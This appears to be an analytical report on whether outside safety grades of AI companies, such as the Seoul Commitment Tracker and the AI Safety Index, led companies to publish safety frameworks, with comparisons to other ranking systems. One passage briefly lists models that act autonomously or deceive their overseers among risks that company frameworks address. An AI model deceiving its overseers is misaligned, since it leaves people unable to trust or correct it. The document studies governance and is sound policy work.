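# Effects of independent safety grades on AI companies and on the governments that host AI summits

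## What did the companies promise, and who grades them?

Independent safety grades are letters, percentages or verdicts that outside bodies give AI companies for how they handle the risks of their models. Non-profit and university groups have issued them since 2023, working largely from what the companies disclose. The grades emerged alongside a series of government summits on AI. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, traces the first three: Bletchley Park in England on 1–2 November 2023, Seoul on 21–22 May 2024 and Paris on 10–11 February 2025. A fourth followed in New Delhi in February 2026. At Seoul, a group of companies made governments a written promise with a deadline. It is hard to judge whether the grades then influenced the companies or the governments that host the summits without knowing what the companies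 promised, who grades them and when the grades come out.

### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments, joint hosts of the Seoul summit, announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Samsung Electronics, Naver, IBM, Cohere, Mistral AI, Inflection AI, Zhipu.ai, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. The text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs. The commitments are voluntary and apply only to "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence.

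Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, a document on how it assesses severe risks from its models and what it will do about them. The core of the framework is a set of thresholds, the points at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The company has to state these thresholds, explain how it chose them and give specific examples. It may define a threshold by what a model can do, the estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, as long as it is possible to assess whether the model has crossed it.

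The company must then set out the process it will follow when a model reaches a threshold. It may continue to develop or deploy the model only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. Under the pause commitment, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold. For example, a company might set its threshold at a model that would let an untrained person make a biological weapon. It could then release a model that reached this level only with safeguards it judged sufficient.

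The other paragraphs cover risk assessment before deployment (and, "as appropriate", during training), security for a trained model's unreleased weights, internal staffing and accountability, and public transparency.

These promises leave the companies a lot of discretion. Each company decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It may change its approach later if it publicly explains why. It may withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. The last paragraph calls for companies to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess whether they follow their frameworks. No clause appoints anyone to judge compliance or sets a penalty. Anyone who wanted to know whether the companies had kept their word would have to work it out themselves, and some of the graders took on that job.

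In its press release of May 2024, the UK government said that companies would publish their frameworks before the Paris summit, "where they have not done so already". Some already had. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that studies the dangerous capabilities of AI systems, dates the first of these documents to September 2023. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened, which brought the number of signatories to twenty. The first count of which companies had complied covers only the original sixteen.

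### The graders and their calendar

The Midas Project, a watchdog non-profit in San Francisco, is the only one of the main graders to assess companies against the Seoul text itself. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker is a report card on the sixteen original signatories.

The AI Safety Index, produced by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with extreme risks from new technology, has a much broader scope. The Institute compiles evidence on each company, and a panel of outside experts assigns letter grades with short justifications and recommendations. In the December 2025 edition, *2025 Winter AI Safety Index* (2025), eight panelists judged eight companies on 35 indicators. By July 2026 the index covered nine companies and used 37 indicators in six domains. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives each company an overall letter grade and a score from 0 to 4.3.

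SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates companies' risk management. Its December 2025 assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, applied 65 weighted criteria to twelve published frameworks. The criteria adapt principles from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and they cover risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. A company can therefore publish a framework on time and still score badly, because the framework is compared with how established high-risk industries manage danger.

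The table below lists their issue dates beside the summits. Time gaps are counted back from a summit's opening day or forward from its closing day, and a gap given as a range covers every possible issue date in the month.

| Grader | What it grades | Scale | Date of issue | Distance from nearest summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI (ratings) | Risk management | Scores | October 2024 | 102–132 days before Paris |
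| Future of Life Institute (AI Safety Index) | General safety practice | Letters | December 2024 | 41–71 days before Paris |
| Midas Project (Seoul Commitment Tracker) | Keeping the Seoul commitments | Letters | 10 February 2025 (online) | Opening day of Paris |
| Midas Project (Seoul Commitment Tracker) | Keeping the Seoul commitments | Letters | 19 February 2025 (press release) | 8 days after Paris |
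| Future of Life Institute (AI Safety Index) | General safety practice | Letters | July 2025 | 140–170 days after Paris |
| Future of Life Institute (AI Safety Index) | General safety practice | Letters | 2 December 2025 | 76 days before Delhi |
| SaferAI (assessment of frameworks) | Content of published frameworks | Weighted score | December 2025 | 47–77 days before Delhi |
| Future of Life Institute (AI Safety Index) | General safety practice | Letters and 0–4.3 | 7 July 2026 | 137 days after Delhi |

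Judging by these dates, only the Midas Project, of the graders in the table, publishes for the summits, when ministers and reporters are paying attention. Researchers did the same earlier, when they graded company policies ahead of Bletchley Park. The AI Safety Index comes out in December and July. The simplest explanation is that it follows a twice-yearly schedule, and AFP's report on the July 2026 edition, carried in NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, called it a "semiannual" ranking.

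A rough comparison with chance also suggests that the index isn't timed to the summits. The Delhi summit opened 370 days after the Paris summit closed, so a report published on a random day in between would fall about 92 days from the nearer summit on average. One of the two editions published in that gap was at least 140 days from the nearer summit and the other was 76, so their average distance was greater than chance would predict. Two dates are weak evidence, and both December editions did come out some weeks before a February summit, early enough for officials to read them. But a grader timing its reports to summits would have little reason to publish in July.

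Delhi is the better test because all three graders were established by then. A search of the Future of Life Institute's site, the Midas Project's press material and reports from the summit found no edition issued for the summit. The Institute's July 2026 table measures each company's trend against "Winter 25", which implies there was no edition in between. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the nearest edition on 2 December. The tracker could have changed around the summit without a new edition, because its author said he would update it as companies changed their policies.

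The graders also had less to grade at the Delhi summit, which ran from 16 to 20 February 2026. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes a turn from theoretical hazards towards spreading the benefits of AI, and Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) found that diffusion and adoption had replaced safety as the organising idea. Companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments there, but according to Financial Express' *Firms make frontier AI impact commitments* (2026), these concern studying how people use AI and testing models in more languages and contexts. No framework was due at the summit, which may be why no one produced a second report card for it, though none of the graders has given this as a reason.

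The dates help show what the grades caused. The tracker went online on the day the promise came due, so any framework a company had published by then came out before its grade. The index mostly appears in months with no summit nearby, so a company that revised its framework soon after a July edition would at least not have been rushing to meet a summit date.

### Keeping a promise and being safe

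A grade for keeping the Seoul commitments measures only whether a company published the document it promised, with the required contents. A grade for safety practice covers far more, and it also covers companies that made no promises at Seoul. Two of the nine companies in the July 2026 index, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, are not signatories. Thirteen of the twenty signatories, including Amazon, Microsoft and Samsung, have no grade in that edition.

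Safety frameworks account for four of the index's 37 indicators, while ten concern information sharing and nine concern current harms. A company's overall grade can therefore differ from its grade for frameworks. In the Future of Life Institute's table, four of the nine companies do better on frameworks than overall, and none does worse. xAI gets a D for its framework and an F overall, Anthropic a B- and a C+, and Meta a C- and a D+. OpenAI is the fourth. Using the overall grades to judge whether companies kept the Seoul promise would slightly underrate these four.

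Press coverage can reasonably lead readers to take the grades as marks for promise-keeping. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios' story on the July index, opens with companies weakening key commitments and then reports Anthropic's C+ and the two Cs below it. The Institute makes the same link. Its executive summary says that even the leading companies are retreating from prior commitments, and Cumming's headline for the December 2025 press release contrasts practices with "public commitments." Both claims may be right, but the grades don't measure the retreat. Some of the retreat is also unrelated to the Seoul commitments. AFP's report mentions companies that once banned military uses of their technology and have since reversed course, but the Seoul text contains no rule on military use.

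In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on eight commitments that firms had made to the American government in 2023, using what each company had disclosed about its own behaviour. OpenAI came first with 83%. The average was 52% overall and only 17% for securing model weights. The Midas Project put Anthropic first for the Seoul commitments. Even among grades for kept promises, the leader depends on which promises are graded, so a phrase like "the safest company according to independent graders" is unclear unless it specifies the graders and the promises.

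### The tracker's results in February 2025

The Midas Project (2025) announced its findings to the press on 19 February. Ten of the sixteen companies had failed to fulfil every component of the promise in public. Six received an F. Anthropic had the highest grade, a B-, and it is the only company to which the announcement attaches a letter. The release does name others:

- Meta, xAI and Mistral AI were among the ten that fell short.
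- OpenAI and Microsoft appear as examples of a fault that the Midas Project found in every company, namely risk thresholds that were vague and left things out.
- OpenAI, Google and Anthropic earned some credit for addressing serious risks specifically, including biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously or deceive their overseers.

The ITU, summarising the tracker later in the year, split the sixteen into six that had fully met the commitments, four that had partly met them and six that had fallen short. METR keeps an ungraded list of which signatories have published a framework, and in March 2025 its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed documents from ten of the original sixteen. It listed none from IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.ai. Most likely, these six are the ones that fell short and got the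 Fs, and Meta and xAI, which had published frameworks, belong to the middle group of four. This is an inference from matching counts, and the announcement does not confirm it.

The letter grades measured more than compliance. Six companies had kept every part of the promise, but none scored above a B-. The rest of the grade came from a judgement of quality made largely by one person.

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's executive director, had put the tracker online nine days earlier, on the first day of the Paris summit. In his LessWrong post announcing it, he told readers not to take the grades too seriously, a warning the press release does not include. He described the grades as "one opinionated take" on the quality of the commitments as written and, where there was evidence, as carried out.

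Johnston's comments on two of the frameworks suggest what he was looking for. Meta had promised to secure its models against theft as far as was "commercially practicable", which Johnston took to mean that the company would do it when it was in its interest. Google had written that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Johnston asked whether policies with such disclaimers really fulfilled a commitment. His doubt was reasonable on a strict reading of the Seoul text, because nothing in it releases a company whose competitors do less. But Google's explanation was more or less that some precautions achieve little when one company takes them alone.

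Johnston wrote that both compliance and quality were much worse than he had hoped. He compared the results with two common accounts of how voluntary frameworks are useful. In the first, there is a race to the top, in which companies try to outdo each other on safety to win talent and public trust. Johnston saw little urgency or rigour. In the second, the frameworks serve as a laboratory for regulation, where companies try different practices and lawmakers later adopt the best. That requires the frameworks to differ in useful ways, and Johnston thought they differed mostly in how vague they were.

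He still hoped that companies would feel more pressure to prove themselves to governments and the public as AI became more powerful. The tracker would help by showing outsiders "that not all voluntary safety frameworks are equally credible". In the press release, Jimmy Pham, the Midas Project's programme manager, called on governments and civil society to stop companies from profiting from the reputation that safety promises bring without keeping those promises. Neither man predicted that companies would rewrite their frameworks in response to their grades.

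## How could a grade change behaviour, and how would one tell?

An independent grade has no legal force, so a low grade can change a company's behaviour only if someone who can influence the company's decisions cares about it. This could happen in at least four ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

### Routes from a grade to a change

The most familiar way a grade could change behaviour is through embarrassment. A company gets a D, and customers, employees or investors think less of it. Managers expect to lose contracts, recruits or capital, so they change something. That expectation alone may be enough. In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) studied the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index, which ranked countries by how cheap and quick their rules made it to run a firm. They argue that governments respond to the ranking because they anticipate how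 investors and voters will react.

If customers, staff or shareholders react to an AI safety grade, there should be some record, such as a contract that mentions the grade, an open letter from employees or a shareholder's question. For companies with traded shares, researchers could also run an event study, which would test whether the share price moved abnormally around the time the grade was published. But if managers change the company's behaviour only because they fear a reaction, the evidence of their motive will be in internal emails, and outsiders will see only the change.

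Second, managers could learn something from a grade. The team that writes a safety framework may not know how it compares with other companies' frameworks, or may have missed a gap that a grader points out. A grade could work this way without any publicity. The best evidence would be a revision that closely follows the grader's criticisms, including those that no journalist reported. SaferAI's 65 criteria are specific enough for a company to use as a checklist.

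Graders can also influence companies before publishing anything, by asking them questions. A company asked about its whistleblowing policy may decide to publish the policy it already has. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much AI developers disclose, also put questions to companies. Evidence of this effect would be new documents released in the weeks before a grade comes out. They would show that the company had disclosed more, though its practices might not have changed.

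Finally, a company may respond to other people who use the grade, such as a reporter who asks for comment on it, a legislator who quotes it at a hearing, or a minister who raises it with an executive. This is probably the easiest route to document, because parliaments and governments keep public records. But a citation shows only that an official knew of the grade, and officials may cite a grade to support something they had already decided to do. Doshi and colleagues point out that governments use the World Bank's ranking to win support at home for policies they already favour.

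### What would have happened without the grade?

Suppose a company gets an F in February and publishes a safety framework in April. It might have published because of the F. It might also have been writing the framework for a February summit and missed the deadline, or preparing for a new law, or planning to publish alongside its next model. The effect of the grade is the difference between what the company did and what it would have done if nobody had graded it. Nobody can observe what it would have done, called the counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it. Four tests help.

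One kind of evidence is the order of events. A framework that a company published before its grade cannot be a response to the grade, although it could be a response to the grader's questions or to the knowledge that a grade was coming. A framework published after the grade is weak evidence that the grade prompted it. For example, the Future of Life Institute issued four editions of its AI Safety Index between December 2024 and July 2026, never more than eight months apart, so any company that revised its framework in that period did so within eight months of an edition, whatever its reasons.

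Checking whether the change fixes the fault that the grader named is more informative. Johnston criticised Meta for promising to secure its models only as far as was "commercially practicable". If Meta deleted that phrase from its next version and left the surrounding text alone, his criticism would be a plausible cause. The loss of the phrase in a complete rewrite would be much weaker evidence. Graders also tend to repeat criticisms that academics, officials and rival companies have already made, so even a close match may not show whose criticism the company listened to.

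A third test compares graded companies with ungraded ones. If both groups were exposed to the same summit and the same laws, one can subtract the change in the ungraded group from the change in the graded group and attribute the remainder to the grades. But there are very few AI companies to compare. The Seoul Commitment Tracker covers all sixteen original signatories, which leaves only the four companies that signed in February 2025 as an ungraded group. Suppose three of the six companies with an F published a framework over the following year, and one of the four ungraded companies did. The rates would be 50% and 25%, but if those four publications were distributed at random among the ten companies, a gap at least that large in favour of the graded companies would occur about 45% of the time.

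The last test is whether a document or an insider cites the grade as a reason for the change. This could be a company's note on what it changed and why, a former employee's account, or an email from a lawsuit. Such evidence is the most direct available, but it can be biased, since a company may prefer to credit its own foresight or may thank a critic out of politeness. The lack of such evidence proves little, because companies seldom explain publicly why they edited a policy.

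### Why bad grades tend to improve anyway

When a grader issues a second edition, the companies that scored worst in the first will often score better. Some of this would happen even if no company had changed anything, because of regression to the mean. A score reflects both the company's real quality and some luck, such as a document the grader missed or an unusually harsh panelist. The companies at the bottom of the first edition are disproportionately those that had bad luck, and their luck is unlikely to be as bad the next time.

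If the average and the spread of scores stay the same, the size of this effect depends on the correlation between the two editions, r:

expected second score = average + r × (first score − average)

If the average score is 50 and the correlation between successive scores is 0.7, a company that scored 20 would be expected to score 29 the next time. A nine-point improvement would then be no evidence that the grade worked. Likewise, a company that scored 80 would be expected to fall to 71.

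Changes in scoring cause a similar problem. The AI Safety Index gained two indicators and one company between its December 2025 and July 2026 editions, so a grade could have changed because the indicators did. One remedy is to rescore the old evidence under the new rules. The World Bank did something like this when it recalculated past figures for its business data after changing its methods, which allowed Doshi and colleagues to compare years. Another remedy is to ignore the later grade and look directly at what the company did. This is fairly easy for safety frameworks, because one can compare the old and new texts.

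### Graded companies may have been different to begin with

Comparing graded and ungraded companies is also unreliable because graders choose prominent companies, not random ones. Prominent companies have more staff to write policies and more reason to expect scrutiny. If they later publish better frameworks than obscure companies do, the cause could be their size or existing plans rather than the grade.

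Wang and colleagues found large differences of this kind in their study of the White House commitments. They drew 30 yes-or-no indicators from the wording of the eight commitments and looked for evidence up to the end of 2024.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. They were also the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models. Given OpenAI's score and the overall average, the other ten companies cannot have averaged more than about 47%. Apple came last with 13%.

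Wang and colleagues published their first scores after the companies did these things, so the scores cannot have caused the gap. Someone who began grading only the Forum's members in 2025, and compared them with the rest a year later, would find a large difference that was mostly there at the start. Comparing how much each group changed, instead of where it ended up, removes a fixed gap like this, but it doesn't help if the leading companies were also improving faster.

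It is also hard to tell which trait put the six ahead, because Forum membership, early signing, size and public attention all go together, and sixteen companies are too few to separate them. Wang and colleagues found that companies which signed earlier scored higher, but this is nearly the same finding as the one about membership, since six of the seven companies that signed in the first round, in July 2023, are the Forum's members. The seventh, Inflection, did not make the top six.

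The scores also depend on what companies chose to disclose. A company scored zero on an indicator if the researchers found no adequate public documentation, even if it was doing the work in private. Wang and colleagues regard this as fair, partly because companies control their own scores by deciding what to publish. But a company could therefore raise its score by publishing more, without making anything safer. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to report, after six months for example, what they did to keep each promise, so that outsiders can tell whether the promise changed anything.

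### Companies and law schools under ratings

Researchers have studied these questions longer in other fields, and environmental ratings are the closest parallel for companies. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, examined environmental ratings meant to help investors choose socially responsible companies. They predicted that poorly rated firms would respond most, particularly if they could improve cheaply or had more to gain from it.

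Chatterji and Toffel's design dealt with several of the problems above. The rating agency, KLD Research & Analytics, had expanded its coverage to many more firms, and they treated the expansion as an event outside the firms' control. They measured the response in toxic emissions, so a firm could not appear to improve just because KLD later scored it more generously. They found that firms with poor initial ratings later improved more than other firms. The difference came mainly from firms in heavily regulated industries and firms with cheap improvements available.

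That is good evidence that ratings can work, but later research suggests that scrutiny can change a firm's behaviour even without a bad rating. Sharkey and Bromley (2015) also used KLD's environmental ratings, and looked at both a firm's own rating status and how many of its peers KLD rated. According to Chicago Booth's *One Way to Tame Polluters*, which summarises their work, being rated led firms to cut pollution whatever rating they received.

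The peer effects that Sharkey and Bromley studied also make it harder to compare graded with ungraded companies. If an unrated firm improves because its competitors have ratings, the unrated group no longer shows what would have happened without ratings, and the comparison understates their effect. AI companies watch one another closely, and an ungraded one can read its competitors' report cards and fix the same faults before anyone grades it.

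*Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) reports that firms rated favourably in KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s, performed worse afterwards as a result. Firms that learn they are ahead may relax. If grades have this effect on AI companies, a study of only the companies with Ds and Fs would overstate the benefit of grading, because it would miss any decline among the leaders. Regression to the mean also makes high scorers fall, so a decline in their grades would need the same scepticism as an improvement among low scorers.

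Companies can also respond to a grade by trying to raise it without improving safety. Espeland and Sauder (2007), in *Rankings and Reactivity*, interviewed people at American law schools about the annual rankings in the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*. They found that schools had shifted money towards whatever raised their position, including scholarships for applicants with high test scores. Some schools gamed the figures by admitting students with weaker scores to part-time programmes, where the ranking didn't count those scores, or by giving temporary jobs to their own unemployed graduates so that they would count as employed.

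Espeland and Sauder had no unranked group to compare with, so their work doesn't measure how large the effect was. Its strength is that insiders named the rankings as the reason for what they did. It also shows that a strong effect isn't necessarily a good one. An AI company could similarly add every heading on a grader's list to its safety framework while testing and releasing models as before.

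### Governments under a ranking

Doshi and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on governments. The World Bank had no authority over national business rules, but it decided to rank countries to pressure them. It first published data online in 2002, followed by a report on 145 countries in 2004, lists of the best and worst performers in 2005 and a full ranking in 2006.

Doshi and colleagues tested whether it became easier to start a business after 2006, using up to four measures from 134 countries: the cost, the number of days, the number of procedures and the minimum capital required. All four improved more after 2006, but they had already been improving for years. After allowing for that trend, only cost and the number of procedures still showed a break. The estimated immediate reductions were about 5% for cost and 2% for procedures, and neither would meet the usual 5% threshold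 for statistical significance. Doshi and colleagues call the effects modest and note that a gradual introduction makes a sudden break hard to detect. Because the full ranking covered all the countries at once, there was also no unranked group that could help separate its effect from other changes in the world.

Some of their other results look more impressive. More than 50 countries had set up or designated committees that used the Bank's indicators to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014 these countries made 2.7 reforms a year, compared with 1.2 in countries without committees. They rose 11 places in the ranking while the others fell 13. Each reform raised them about 1.03 places, compared with 0.55 for the others, which suggests that they chose reforms for their effect on the ranking.

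It's hard to know how much of this the ranking caused. The two groups were similar in growth, income and initial rank, but governments already keen on deregulation may have been more likely to form a committee. The committees' start dates are also unknown, so one cannot check whether the reforms came later.

Statements by officials are harder to explain away. Doshi and colleagues found 51 English-language news stories from 2016 in which senior officials from 26 countries discussed the index. Officials from half of these countries publicly committed to a target rank. Indonesia's president wanted his country to move from 109th to 40th, and one of his ministers said that his ministry had written a regulation in response to the World Bank's survey. The minister's statement is the kind of evidence that the fourth test requires, because an insider names the ranking, the change and the link between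 them.

Doshi and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether investors pay attention to such rankings, which most studies have to assume. They gave 150 investment professionals in the United States the same four economic facts about an unnamed emerging economy. Some participants also learned that it ranked 30th for ease of doing business, some that it ranked 130th, and a control group learned nothing about its rank. Everyone then rated how likely they were to recommend investing there, from 1 to 7.

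| Comparison | Difference in points | Difference after controls for the investor's background and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 30 against rank 130 | 1.13 | 1.11 |
| No rank against rank 130 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| Rank 30 against no rank | 0.15 | 0.40 |

The first gap is well supported. The second is significant in the simpler analysis but only marginally so after the controls, and the third is indistinguishable from zero. The results suggest that a bad rank does harm while a good one adds little, so the countries at the bottom would have the most reason to act. The experiment measured stated intentions when participants had very little other information, so it shows that rankings can sway investors but not how much money moves.

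Critics also object that the index measured rules as written. Other researchers compared it with surveys of firms and found that the written rules were largely unrelated to what firms experienced. Some firms in low-ranked countries got construction permits faster than firms in high-ranked ones. Grading an AI company's published safety framework has a similar problem, because the text may be a poor guide to what the company does when a model is ready for release.

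### Thirty years of grading the G7

The closest parallel to the Seoul commitments comes from the G7, a group of large democracies whose leaders meet every year and make many voluntary promises. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto grades whether the members keep them. Its list of *G7/8 Compliance Studies* goes back to the promises made at Lyon in 1996. Analysts give each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for work in progress and −1 for non-compliance. *Raising Compliance with G20 Commitments* describes the same method for a sister project on the G20.

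The group sends drafts out for comment and publishes just before leaders meet again, so a member can supply missing evidence and has a reason to worry about the result. The *Interim Compliance Report on the 2025 Kananaskis Summit* covered 20 priority commitments out of 148. The final version, *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), came out on 10 June 2026, just before the next summit at Evian.

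Compliance with G7 summit commitments has risen over the decades. *G7 France*, a volume on the Evian summit, puts average compliance with trade commitments at 52% for 1975–2003 and 78% for 2004–2024. Compliance with development commitments was 50% in the late 1990s and averaged 77% over the whole period from 1996 to 2024. These figures don't show that grading caused the rise, because the period with the lower trade average includes eight summits that the group's reports already covered.

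The early scores also rest on few commitments. According to *Comparing G7/8, G20 and BRICS Compliance* (Bracht and Nguyen, 2018), researchers assessed no more than four commitments from any summit in the 1980s, and only one of 23 from the 1982 summit. Leaders may also have started to make promises that were easier to keep, which could raise the average score without any greater effort.

Two searches found no study of whether the group's reports raised compliance. The closest work is on the governments' own accountability mechanisms, their formal arrangements for following up on promises. Kirton and Cormier (2015), in *The Course and Causes of Compliance with G7 Climate Change Commitments*, suggested governments could improve compliance by using these mechanisms more and having ministers meet more often.

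Cormier (2018), in *Explaining G8 Compliance*, tested the idea on 2,764 observations. Compliance was higher when accountability mechanisms were combined with ministerial meetings, but the coefficients were negative for mechanisms combined with G20 meetings, with hosting the summit and with economic size. None of his models explained much more than 1% of the variation. Even if the positive result is right, it concerns governments that agreed to follow up on their own commitments, so it would be a stretch to apply it to grades from an outside university group.

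After three decades of regular reports on the same governments, it is still unknown whether the grading works. AI safety grades have existed for a few years and cover far fewer promises. The Toronto group grades the governments that made the promises, whereas the AI graders grade companies. A minister who hosts a summit therefore looks bad only if people blame the host for promises the companies broke.

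### How much of this carries over to AI companies?

AI companies most clearly meet the condition that improvement is cheap. Writing a missing section of a safety framework costs very little compared with training a model. Protecting model weights from a capable thief costs much more, and refusing to release a profitable model could cost more still. If AI companies behave like the firms that Chatterji and Toffel studied, grades should affect documents first and expensive practices last. The very low average for securing model weights in Wang and colleagues' study fits this, although companies also have good reasons to keep their security arrangements secret.

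Chatterji and Toffel found that firms responded more strongly to poor ratings in industries where regulators were already active, presumably because a poor rating there could draw a regulator's attention. It is unclear how far this applies to AI companies, since no regulator enforces the Seoul commitments. A grade may have more influence where new laws require documents similar to those companies promised in Seoul, but its effect would then be harder to separate from the law's.

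There is also no single AI safety ranking that everyone watches. Doshi and colleagues counted media mentions of the World Bank's index and seven competitors between 2010 and 2017, and the Bank's index received 65% of them. That index also had the Bank's prestige, and an American aid agency used some of its components to decide which countries would get money. The AI graders are small non-profits with different scales and criteria. A company that does badly with one of them can point to a better result from another, or dispute the method.

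Like the ranked countries, AI companies compete for the same investors. They also compete for a small pool of researchers, some of whom care a great deal about safety. A poor grade could therefore plausibly embarrass a company into changing its behaviour. Evidence from inside the companies is needed to tell whether investors and researchers read the grades, and whether managers think they do. The tracker covers only sixteen companies and the latest index only nine, so statistics are unlikely to show whether the grades changed behaviour. The evidence has to come mostly from dated versions of the frameworks, the exact wording of what changed, and the reasons that people at the companies gave.

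## Did grades lead companies to publish safety frameworks?

By the end of 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a safety framework. Six of the twelve published their first one in the week ending on the day of the Paris deadline, and only one published its first afterwards. The deadline therefore looks like a much stronger cause than any grade. The argument that grades led companies to publish depends on a few companies with low marks that published late, above all xAI.

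### The week of the Paris deadline

Anthropic released its first safety framework in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, according to METR's *Published company policies*. METR's first comparison of such frameworks, in August 2024, also covered two others, from OpenAI and from Google DeepMind, the laboratory that writes Google's framework.

Most of the later dates are partly inferred. METR also keeps a running list of frameworks, which it put online on 8 February 2025. The list isn't alphabetical, and the companies whose dates are known from other evidence appear in chronological order, so it seems to follow the order of publication. Johnston, who built the Seoul Commitment Tracker, said on 10 February that Meta's framework had come out that week, and xAI released a draft for the summit. G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon come between Meta and xAI on the list, so they very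 probably published in the same few days. Naver and Magic come before Meta, and their frameworks date from 2024.

The table counts days from 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit opened. Where an exact date is uncertain, the table gives a range that covers every date the evidence allows. The last column includes only grades from SaferAI, the AI Safety Index and the tracker.

| Signatory | First framework | Days from the deadline | Grades beforehand |
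|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 499–528 before | None |
| OpenAI | By August 2024 | At least 163 before | None |
| Google | By August 2024 | At least 163 before | None |
| Naver | 2024 | At least 41 before | None |
| Magic (joined February 2025) | 2024 | At least 41 before | None |
| Meta | 3–10 February 2025 | 0–7 before | SaferAI, October 2024; Index, December 2024 |
| G42 | 3–10 February 2025 | 0–7 before | None |
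| Cohere | 3–10 February 2025 | 0–7 before | None |
| Microsoft | 3–10 February 2025 | 0–7 before | None |
| Amazon | 3–10 February 2025 | 0–7 before | None |
| xAI | 3–10 February 2025 (draft) | 0–7 before | SaferAI, October 2024; Index, December 2024 |
| Nvidia (joined February 2025) | March–December 2025 | 19–324 after | None |
| IBM | Only a summary of existing practices | – | Tracker, February 2025 |
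| Samsung Electronics | Only a framework for AI on its devices | – | Tracker, February 2025 |
| Inflection AI | None by December 2025 | – | Tracker, February 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None by December 2025 | – | Tracker, February 2025 |
| Mistral AI | None by June 2026 | – | SaferAI, October 2024; tracker, February 2025 |
| Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) | None by June 2026 | – | Index, December 2024, July and December 2025; tracker, February 2025 |
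| MiniMax (joined February 2025) | None by December 2025 | – | None |
| 01.ai (joined February 2025) | None by December 2025 | – | None |

The original signatories had 265 days between the announcement at Seoul and the opening of the Paris summit. If the six February documents had come out on random days in that period, the expected number in the last eight days would have been about 0.2.

The tracker went online on 10 February, too late to explain this cluster. Even a company that published later that day would have had only hours to react. Companies sometimes act in anticipation of a grade, but there is no sign that these companies knew about this one in advance.

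The companies could expect somebody to check. Governments had set the date in public, reporters would be in Paris, and METR published its list two days before the summit. Fear of being named for missing the deadline may well have hurried some of the six. But any public deadline creates that fear, whether or not anyone grades the companies afterwards, so it counts as part of the deadline's effect.

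The deadline also had a limited effect. At the start of 2025, twelve of the original sixteen signatories still had no framework, and only half of them produced one in time.

### The grades of late 2024

Two sets of grades came early enough that they could have led xAI and Meta to publish safety frameworks. Both companies ranked at or near the bottom in SaferAI's ratings of October 2024 and the first AI Safety Index of December 2024, and both published their frameworks in February 2025.

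The other companies make it less convincing that grades led to publication. Of the twelve companies that had no framework at the start of 2025, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute had graded four: Meta, xAI, Mistral and Zhipu.ai. Two of those four published a framework by the deadline, and so did four of the eight that neither organisation had graded, which is half of each group.

Graded companies were no more likely than ungraded ones to publish safety frameworks. Even if they had been, that would have been weak evidence that the grades had an effect, because graders pick prominent developers, which might have published frameworks anyway.

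Twelve companies are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Even if a low grade raised a company's chance of publishing on time from 50% to 75%, there would be about a 26% chance that two or fewer of the four graded companies published on time. Some of the other eight companies had appeared in older scorecards such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

xAI published a draft safety framework in the week of a summit and promised to finish it later, which also suggests that it wanted something to show by that date. A bad rating from the previous autumn gave it a reason to write a better policy, but no particular reason to publish an unfinished one that week.

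Meta's case is harder to interpret because it published a complete framework. However, it had been obliged to publish one since May 2024, five months before SaferAI's first ratings. If the grades affected Meta, they affected how it met that obligation. Such an effect might show in the framework's content, but we can't infer it from the publication date.

### Low grades after the deadline

The months after the Paris summit are a better test of whether grades led companies to publish frameworks, because the deadline had passed but the grading continued. The six companies with an F from the tracker, probably the six original signatories without a full framework, had the most to gain from publishing one, and doing so would have had few drawbacks for them.

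METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) gives the same total, so eight of the twenty companies that had promised to publish one had not done so. By then the graders had issued two more editions of the index, and a California law had begun to require frameworks from large developers.

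IBM has published a summary of its existing governance practices, and Samsung has published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR leaves both documents off its main list. Its descriptions of them have not changed since its March 2025 list, so neither company appears to have gone further after its F.

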